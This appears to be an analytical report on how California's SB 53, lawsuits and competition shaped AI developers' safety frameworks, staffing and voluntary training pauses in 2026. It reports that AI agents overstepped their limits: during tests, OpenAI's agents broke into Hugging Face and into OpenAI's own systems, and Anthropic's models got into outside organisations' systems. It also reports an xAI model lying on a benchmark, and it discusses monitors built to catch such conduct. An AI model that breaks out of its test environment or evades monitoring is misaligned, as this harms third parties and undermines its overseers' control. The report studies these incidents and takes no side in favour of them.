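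On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion but not the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July, though OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal security.

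This was a change of position for OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and supported it only after Newsom signed it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI-control company, on one possible motive. Kimura argues that stricter rules would cost smaller rivals more and so protect OpenAI's lead, though he thinks the rules may be needed anyway. In 2025, OpenAI itself told Newsom that large firms could absorb such costs but young companies often couldn't.

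The request also fits the theory that competition causes neglect, since a developer would be more willing to monitor every test if its rivals had to as well. But a company that wanted to look responsible after a scandal might have made the same request, so the request is only weak evidence about why the monitoring was missing in July.

### Why the protections were missing

The contrast between OpenAI's well-protected product and its poorly protected test doesn't by itself show that enforcement took anything away from the tests. The contrast fits crowding out, since states were investigating ChatGPT's effects on users and nobody was inspecting OpenAI's internal tests. But OpenAI would probably have protected its product more heavily even without the states, because customers and journalists can see what ChatGPT does.

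The timing also gives little support to the crowding-out explanation. The states sent their subpoenas over ChatGPT in June, after an OpenAI team had seen the first warning signs in May. Private lawsuits over chatbots had begun earlier, so legal pressure could still have been drawing staff away. But OpenAI was monitoring most of its internal coding agents, though no agency required it to. It clearly put some value on this kind of work ($v_b$ in the two-risk model), and the pressure over ChatGPT had not eliminated that work.

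Work on the product had even produced a safeguard that would have helped, an automatic reviewer of agents' actions. After the intrusion, OpenAI ran it on records of what the agents had done and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In the two-risk model, this benefit from product work is a negative $k$, and OpenAI didn't take advantage of it. BP missed a similar chance during its benzene project.

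At the August hearing, OpenAI gave a technical explanation. John Lindsay, who works on security there, told the committees that the test had weaker safeguards "by necessity". This is convincing for the filters, because a test of hacking ability has to let the model hack. It is much less convincing for monitoring, because software can read a model's reasoning without stopping the model from solving the problem. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the intrusion. It evidently thinks it can monitor these tests and still learn from them.

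That leaves baseline neglect as the most likely explanation for the missing monitoring, though competition may be only part of the cause. California alleges that OpenAI rushed, and OpenAI says its new safeguards need a meaningful amount of computing power, which it could otherwise use for research. But there are also signs of doubt and disorganisation, which could have led to the same mistakes at a company with no competitors. The staff on call in June didn't think the activity was serious enough to stop the test, and what one team learned in May didn't reach the leaders who needed it in July.

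Anthropic's experience is weak evidence for the same conclusion. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this, and that the company was now adding monitoring to tests that use the internet. The states' subpoenas over ChatGPT went to OpenAI, so a similar gap at Anthropic suggests a shared cause.

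But Anthropic is a poor comparison group. An outside contractor had mistakenly left Anthropic's test connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out. Anthropic's managers may also have been reacting to the legal pressure on OpenAI. The Hugging Face intrusion is a single case, and nobody can observe what OpenAI would have monitored in a year without chatbot investigations.

OpenAI's internal records could still help distinguish between the explanations. The most useful records would show whether anyone proposed monitoring these tests before July, and why the company didn't do it. If a manager replied that the engineers were busy with the ChatGPT subpoenas, that would be strong evidence of crowding out. If the manager replied that monitoring would delay the next model, that would point to competition. A trial showing that monitoring distorted the scores would support the technical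 explanation. If nobody proposed monitoring, the most likely cause is that OpenAI underestimated the danger. It would also help to know whether monitoring had once covered such tests and then stopped.

METR and Redwood couldn't look for these records because, according to Mission Local, they had agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded. California's lawyers are more likely to find them, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over its internal messages.

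## What developers' safety frameworks promise beyond the law

Outsiders can compare OpenAI's published promises with what the law requires, though they can't read its internal messages. A promise that goes beyond the law suggests a company values some safety work that no agency enforces. If the company withdraws such a promise because a state could now enforce it, the law may have reduced the safety work it was meant to protect.

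### Separate documents for regulators

Developers were writing safety frameworks before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison that predates SB 53, found that nine companies had set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards. The nine companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

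Anthropic and OpenAI have since divided their promises between a voluntary policy and a compliance document. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The company's older policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is still voluntary. A footnote in the current version, 3.4 of 8 July, leaves SB 53's requirements to separate documents.

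OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, covers both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". Practices that go beyond those requirements belong in its older *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025).

OpenAI's voluntary framework and its compliance document use almost identical words to describe the danger of a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In the voluntary framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the compliance document, it promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. The compliance document covers internal use of a model only "in some cases", when the model might get around oversight.

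But the compliance document covers some risks more fully. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its voluntary framework in 2025, but "harmful manipulation" is now one of four risks in the compliance document. Loss of control is another, with three tiers of severity, though OpenAI calls most of that scheme exploratory. The voluntary framework treats most of the abilities that could lead to loss of control only as subjects for research. It counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above SB 53's threshold. So the law seems to have widened the range of risks OpenAI writes about, while the firmest promises remain outside the document the law covers.

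### Why an enforceable promise may be a smaller one

Under SB 53, the state can penalise a large developer for breaking any specific promise in its framework. In 2024, before any such law existed, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own policy and published the shortfalls. Anthropic (2026) still lists them on its page about the policy's history. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

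If Anthropic had made the same promises in a framework under SB 53, each shortfall it admitted could have been a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. A company can avoid that risk by promising to test "regularly" instead of every three months. It might also stop publishing its shortfalls.

Anthropic loosened its testing promise in 2024, from every three months to every six, because it thought the shorter interval led to rushed tests. No state could have fined it at the time. A company may therefore loosen a promise for reasons unrelated to the law, so we can't assume that a change after January 2026 was a response to SB 53.

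The maximum fine is also very small for these companies. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks developers' promises, points out that $1 million does little to deter a company worth $730 billion, as OpenAI was in early 2026. Gallagher also argues that Anthropic treated the law as a reason to minimise its commitments. These two claims seem to conflict, because a company that isn't deterred by the fine should have little reason to withdraw promises to avoid it.

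Both can be true if withdrawing a promise costs almost nothing. Keeping a promise to test every internal model might cost millions of dollars a year, while leaving it out of a compliance document takes a few hours of a lawyer's time. A violation can also bring a lawsuit, demands for internal records and bad press, which probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

A company that promises less may still do the same work, but public promises can help its safety team get resources. Anthropic says it publishes safety goals partly to force progress on work that would otherwise be hard to prioritise and may conflict with commercial aims.

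In the two-risk model, suppose that the two kinds of work don't interact ($k = 0$), so the firm's unpoliced work $b$ equals its value to the firm, $v_b$. Let $v_b$ be 1 without a public promise and 1.3 with one, because managers don't want the public to see them break it. If the state can also penalise a breach, $v_b$ rises to 1.4. This penalty raises the work from 1.3 to 1.4 if the firm leaves the promise in place, but lowers it to 1 if the firm responds by withdrawing the promise. The fall to 1 would be a form of crowding out, because enforcing promises would reduce work on a hazard that the state can't police directly.

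If the firm moves the promise to a voluntary policy, the work stays at about 1.3. Anthropic and OpenAI have done roughly this by keeping two documents. The voluntary policy still carries some legal risk, because breaking it could count as deception.

### What changed after January 2026

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the company's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, still included this promise.

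Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to very advanced models, such as one that could replace its entire research staff, and depend on its competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its close rivals can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If even one close rival is careless, neither promise applies, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

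Anthropic's stated reason is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". As a further reason, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that the old rules put Anthropic under great pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could have forced a costly slowdown. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

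Companies rarely announce that legal advice led them to weaken a promise, so the fact that Anthropic didn't mention liability proves little. A better reason to believe Anthropic is that its policy was already voluntary. It had moved its legal duties to a separate compliance document in December, so it had little to gain legally by weakening the policy in February. The law more plausibly explains why the compliance document, as Gallagher describes it, defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them.

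In December, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". It later openly gave up its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to make a commitment it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

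OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, months before SB 53 became law. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but could now release even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. The framework lets OpenAI lower safeguards in this way only if it publicly acknowledges the change, judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. This is good evidence that competition can weaken a promise even when no law contributes.

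The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED. All four face both SB 53 and strong competition, so the pattern can't show which mattered more.

Some later changes were more technical. A model can cross Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research by doubling the overall pace of AI progress. Since July 2026, Anthropic has specified that keeping progress at its usual pace doesn't meet this test. For example, if progress would fall to a quarter of its usual speed without AI tools, tools that bring it back to normal make it four times as fast as it would otherwise be, but they don't count because the overall pace hasn't increased. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. That is a reasonable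 technical argument, although the change makes the threshold harder to reach.

The table covers the main promises Anthropic and OpenAI make. RAND Security Level 4 is a demanding standard for protecting models from theft by well-resourced states.

| Subject | What SB 53 requires | Promises that go further | Dropped or softened since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | A published method for managing the risk, and summaries of any assessments | Anthropic: a public analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risk | OpenAI: says safeguards for internal models with strong hacking ability apply only if they can also act alone for long periods |
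| Loss of control | A published plan that covers it | Anthropic: public risk reports every three to six months | Anthropic: expects to be able to argue that its models won't commit catastrophic sabotage, but no longer guarantees it |
| Automated AI research | No specific duty | OpenAI: halt development of a model that can fully automate AI research until it has specified adequate safeguards | Anthropic: a narrower threshold |
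| Security | Published practices for protecting unreleased models | Anthropic: keep or improve its current protections and fund ambitious security research | Anthropic: treats security near RAND Level 4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, not a promise of its own |
| Pausing | No duty | Anthropic: delay in some situations that depend on rivals | Anthropic: dropped its promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards |

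### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity ability under its Preparedness Framework. For such a model, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken SB 53, California's AI safety law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

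OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have "long-range autonomy", the ability to work through a long series of steps without human direction. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said publicly that the wording didn't look ambiguous.

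The framework only weakly supports OpenAI's reading. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the column explaining why strong hacking ability is dangerous, but the column listing the required safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI published its narrower reading in the model's safety report, when it already needed that reading to justify the release.

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI also conceded that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. It had assumed that the model was over the threshold for hacking ability because it couldn't rule this out, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy. If it had, it would have needed safeguards that it admitted it didn't have, because its monitoring of internal use checked activity only afterwards and couldn't prevent harm.

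The California attorney general's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding appears to have followed by early December 2026, and the state's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion relies on older laws.

OpenAI's next steps fit the theory that developers promise less when their promises can be enforced. It said it would write the narrower meaning into future versions of the framework. Nolan's report treated that framework as legally binding, but in May OpenAI published the separate compliance document, which has no equivalent of the disputed clause. A lawyer who wanted to avoid another such allegation would probably have recommended this. However, OpenAI also needed a document for the EU's Code of Practice before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, and Anthropic had already separated its compliance document from its framework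 without any dispute.

Competition could also explain why OpenAI didn't delay the release to add safeguards, since Nolan describes GPT-5.3-Codex as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding. Even the stricter reading of the framework might not have covered the unmonitored tests behind the Hugging Face intrusion. That reading applies to "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could have argued that a test isn't deployment.

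Other developers have also decided for themselves when their promises apply. In August 2025, xAI said it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so xAI was avoiding the promise for some reason other than that law.

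Google's framework calls for new tests when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

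These disputes arise from vague conditions, and the state could reduce that vagueness by requiring more detail. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that California still has to decide how much detail frameworks must include as it implements SB 53. More detail would make violations easier to prove, but it would also give companies more reason to choose promises that are easy to keep.

### Promises that no law required

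Anthropic has also added commitments since SB 53 took effect. It had promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its most capable future models because it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. On 10 February 2026 it published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of its risk reports. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. These measures apply to the kinds of risk agencies find hardest to inspect. They also show that Anthropic didn't weaken every promise in response to an enforceable law and intense competition.

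But most of the new promises concern disclosure and procedure, while the one that Anthropic dropped could have stopped it from training a model. A risk report takes staff time, but a halt in training could put a company behind its competitors. The promises that survived are therefore mostly the less burdensome ones, as we would expect from the competition explanation.

OpenAI added stronger protections after the July intrusion. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a system that monitors a model's internal signals, actions and available reasoning. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

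These measures go well beyond what SB 53 requires, and OpenAI has continued to add to them. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In October, OpenAI reported stronger containment for internal tests. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

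The timing makes this only moderate evidence that OpenAI values unenforced safety work for its own sake. OpenAI announced the new monitoring after an embarrassing failure, when several states were already asking questions. It may also have needed new rules because the old ones no longer suited its models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached the framework's highest thresholds. Until then, the promise to "halt further development" had not constrained OpenAI, because none of its models had come close to those thresholds. We will learn more about how much OpenAI values that promise when we see whether the revised framework keeps it.

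SB 53 requires a developer to follow its safety framework, but OpenAI announced the new measures in blog posts, which the law does not require it to follow. If OpenAI added the 30-minute rule to its compliance document, California could penalise it for missing the deadline.

### Promises and actual work

The number of commitments in a safety framework is a poor measure of how much safety work a company does, because a company can do more or less than it promises. xAI did less than its documents promised. OpenAI argued that its framework didn't require safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it had already been monitoring its internal use of Codex for about five months when it released the model.

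The public documents may also be incomplete. OpenAI's compliance document only summarizes the safety framework that the company keeps under the EU's Code of Practice. The full version could contain firmer promises that outsiders haven't seen.

Anthropic's risk reports come closer to describing practice. The company promises that each report will discuss noteworthy differences between its safeguards and those in the previous report, so readers could compare reports to see whether and when a safeguard disappeared. But Anthropic writes the reports itself. It has to bring in an outside reviewer only if the trust asks for a review, or if the model is highly capable and the redactions hide information that matters to the overall risk. The reports must describe the company's tests and safeguards, but they don't have to include how many people work on them or how much computing power they get.

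## Where developers' safety money, staff and delays go

No leading AI developer regularly publishes its safety budget or the share of its computing power that goes to safety. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. That fraction could be 5 percent or 40, and those efforts include campaigning for regulation as well as research.

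A shortage of money probably isn't what limits safety work at Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the document the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Hiring 200 more safety researchers at $2 million a year each would cost $400 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of the cash it held. Shortages of specialists, computing power and executives' time are more likely to limit safety work.

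More staff might not solve the problem either. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. A company without a plan could double its alignment team and still not know how to control a much more capable model.

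### Teams that closed before the lawsuits

The best-known cuts to long-term safety staff happened at OpenAI, before most of the legal pressure over chatbots. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 it dissolved the team after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

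Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that summer that the number of people working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one person's estimate, but few better figures exist for any developer.

The first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT came in August 2025, 15 months after the team closed, so it can't have caused the closure. OpenAI was already facing some enforcement by then, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had been investigating it under consumer-protection law since July 2023. But Leike complained about products, not investigators, which seems to fit the competition explanation for baseline neglect.

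OpenAI also closed a team on readiness for advanced AI in October 2024 and its small "mission alignment" team in February 2026. The 2026 closure came while OpenAI was facing lawsuits over ChatGPT. But companies often move people when they close a team, and the same researchers may continue their work under another manager, so a list of closures is a poor guide to how much work has stopped.

In December 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness, the person in charge of its work on severe risks. His post mentioned both the effect of models on mental health and their growing skill at hacking. If one executive handles both, lawsuits over mental health could take up time that would otherwise go to catastrophic risk.

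### What the companies publish

Published research is easier to count than staff. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, written between January 2020 and March 2025, from a public research database and the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They split the credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half an OpenAI paper. By this count, the five companies produced 1,527 papers and the six universities 3,578.

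A language model picked out the papers on safety and reliability. Separately, the researchers searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words related to eight areas, such as "clinician" for medicine and "phishing" for misinformation. They found the equivalent of 67 corporate papers, or 4 percent, and 217 academic ones, or 6 percent.

The 4 percent is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which were not about safety. About 16 percent of the companies' papers, or roughly 244, were about safety, and the 67 look less scarce compared with that number.

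Still, the search found few corporate papers on some risks that had already led to lawsuits. Nearly 30 copyright suits were pending against AI developers, but only two of the papers were about copyright. Six dealt with behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, but none covered addiction or users' emotional attachment to chatbots, over which families had already sued Character.AI. Accuracy had the most papers, with 24.

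Most of the companies' researchers were working on alignment and testing, which are much closer to the risks that no agency polices. If enforcement crowded out other safety work in a simple way, they would have been studying whatever the companies were being sued over.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with dangers to human survival. They argue that worry about distant catastrophes has drawn corporate research away from present harms, which would be the reverse of the crowding out this report examines.

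Companies don't do alignment research only to prevent catastrophe. Training methods that might keep a powerful model under control also make a chatbot follow instructions, which customers pay for. A count of alignment papers therefore overstates how much unenforced safety work companies do for its own sake.

Papers are an even worse measure of work on policed risks. A company being sued over a harm has good reason not to publish what it knows about that harm, because the other side's lawyers can read what it publishes. Strauss and colleagues themselves call companies' secrecy about usage data "an economically rational response to litigation risk".

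The search could also easily have missed a paper on protecting teenagers from a chatbot. The terms listed for behavioural risks include "addictive" and "sycophancy", but none of the listed terms is "suicide", "self-harm", "child" or "teenager".

The companies also became more secretive over the period. They seem to have published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind, possibly to avoid helping competitors. These counts are good evidence that lawsuits did not pull published research toward the subjects of the lawsuits. They don't cover engineers who never publish, so they can't show whether lawsuits took those engineers away from other safety work.

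### Grades for present harms and existential safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies on both kinds of risk. Seven outside experts graded nine developers from A+ to F on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. In the index, "existential safety" covers a company's strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control, its internal monitoring, its technical safety research and its support for outside research.

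| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D− | F |
| Z.ai | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

No company scored higher on existential safety than on current harms. On a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, companies averaged about 1.3 on current harms and 0.4 on existential safety.

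Crowding out would produce this gap, but so would baseline neglect. The differences between companies are slightly more informative. OpenAI ties with Anthropic for the best grade on existential safety, even though it has faced some of the heaviest legal pressure. If enforcement were the main reason for weak work in this area, OpenAI's grade should be among the worst. Mistral and xAI failed in both categories, and the panel found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

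That pattern suggests that some companies take safety more seriously, or have more people to work on it, and so do better on both. But enforcement could still have crowded out other safety work at OpenAI, which might have earned a C on existential safety if no state had investigated ChatGPT.

The "current harms" category also only roughly matches the risks that agencies police. It includes benchmark scores, privacy, watermarks on AI-generated content and, for the first time, military use, which state attorneys general don't police. Some reviewers rated Anthropic lower because of its military work. A grade for child safety alone might be quite different.

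Expert grading is better at showing whether safety work is adequate than at showing how much of it there is. The panel graded companies against absolute standards and called even the constructive efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate". A company that doubled its loss-of-control team from 50 people to 100 could still get a D, because the reviewers might think that 100 people with today's methods can't make a superhuman system safe. In the notation used at the start, the grades reflect the distance between $E$ and $E^*$ rather than the distance between $E$ and $E_0$, which is the relevant one for crowding out.

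The institute's index relies mostly on public evidence, so a secretive company may get a lower grade than its work deserves. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. All four failed on existential safety, but so did Meta and Z.ai, which did answer. The institute also campaigns on large-scale risks and wants the index to put pressure on companies, so low grades for existential safety are to be expected. Still, the agreement of seven reviewers, including academics who study the technical problems, is some evidence that the grades are sound.

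Repeated grading could eventually provide a better test. The Future of Life Institute publishes the index twice a year and kept 35 of its indicators from the previous edition. If a company's existential safety grade dropped after states sued it, while its competitors' grades held steady, that would be a sign of crowding out. But because the index covers nine companies and uses coarse letter grades, only a large drop would be convincing.

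### How quickly companies acted on child safety

Child safety is the clearest example of a policed risk that developers had to deal with in a hurry. The main events of the first 15 months were these:

| Date | Pressure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A mother sues Character.AI over her son's suicide | Character.AI announces new protections for minors |
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children | |
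| 26 August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sue OpenAI | OpenAI admits that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
| 2 September 2025 | | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
| 11 September 2025 | The FTC orders seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions | |
| 16 September 2025 | The Senate holds a hearing with bereaved parents | OpenAI announces plans to estimate users' ages |
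| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 28 October 2025 | Senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors | |
| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |
| 20 January 2026 | | OpenAI starts to roll out age estimation |

OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raine suit and 18 days after the FTC's orders. That is fast for a product with hundreds of millions of users, though the company may have started work earlier. Age estimation took about four months from announcement to rollout.

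It's hard to tell which pressure led to OpenAI's promise of 2 September. The attorneys general's letter and the Raine suit came one day apart, and both made headlines. OpenAI made the promise before the FTC had done anything public about companion chatbots, so press coverage and a private suit may have been enough.

Character.AI's record is more informative about enforcement. The company responded to the first suit with warnings and filters but kept open-ended chat available to teenagers for another year. It ended that access about seven weeks after the FTC's orders and one day after the Senate bill. Closing part of the product to minors cost far more than adding a warning, and the company did it only once federal action looked likely.

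Developers have acted about as fast on loss of control after a public embarrassment. OpenAI announced new monitoring 28 days after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reported its own three break-ins on 30 July 2026 and published a list of changes 32 days later. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which contains the list, attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

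A visible failure seems to explain much of the speed of OpenAI's response on child safety, so that response doesn't show that enforcement alone sets a developer's priorities.

Work on severe misuse has continued in the meantime, but more slowly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set on 19 February 2026, to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to do this. The company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The work took over seven months, compared with five weeks for parental controls, but it was a research problem and nobody knew beforehand whether it could be solved.

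No one outside the companies knows whether the child-safety push took anyone away from work on loss of control. Parental controls are built mostly by product engineers, who would probably not have been studying deceptive models. On 17 September 2025, in the middle of that push, OpenAI and Apollo Research published work on training models to scheme less. The research must have begun well before the Raine suit, so its publication shows only that the suit didn't prevent its release.

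### Pauses that no agency ordered

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back their training, although no authority had told them to. These decisions appear to be the most expensive unenforced safety work on record, and they are evidence against the idea that developers do only what an enforcer demands.

In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI cited the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described this pause publicly on 18 November.

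Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

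Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how quickly AI might advance, think it is much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the true figure is probably slightly higher. While they wait, the company's researchers can keep improving their methods with existing models, so the training run starts with better methods.

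Anthropic's other new measure may cause a longer delay. It will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. If the rule lasts until AI can do nearly all office work, Lifland's median estimate is that it would delay that milestone by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent, and the model rests on very uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research.

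All of these numbers measure how much time the world gains. A delay that gains only three days can still be worthwhile, because a developer that spends six weeks securing its next model makes theft less likely whenever the dangerous capabilities arrive. To judge whether developers value unenforced safety work, we also need to know what the delay cost the company, which could be much more than the delay's benefit.

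Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the company lost by the six-week delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, it lost very little. Investors didn't seem alarmed. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, though Amodei's essay contained other announcements and one morning's price is weak evidence.

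The delay was also a little more than investors had reason to expect. Mowshowitz had read the October filing to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless its competitors did too, except to let outside evaluators into the company. A month later, Anthropic briefly slowed down on its own.

Several motives could have led to these pauses. By September a group of attorneys general was looking into the Hugging Face intrusion, and a second escape would have looked very bad in court. OpenAI's managers may well have considered this when they stopped training. Anthropic had less to fear from the states, but it had its own break-ins to explain, and outside researchers at METR were due to review them.

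Politics may have mattered more at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presents the delay as a step toward a federal law he wants Congress to pass. Lotz notes that power in Washington was about to change hands. A company that already meets a strict standard can gain from a law that imposes it on rivals, as Innes and Sam noted about pollution. Amodei also says that responsible practices help Anthropic hire. New recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in the same practices.

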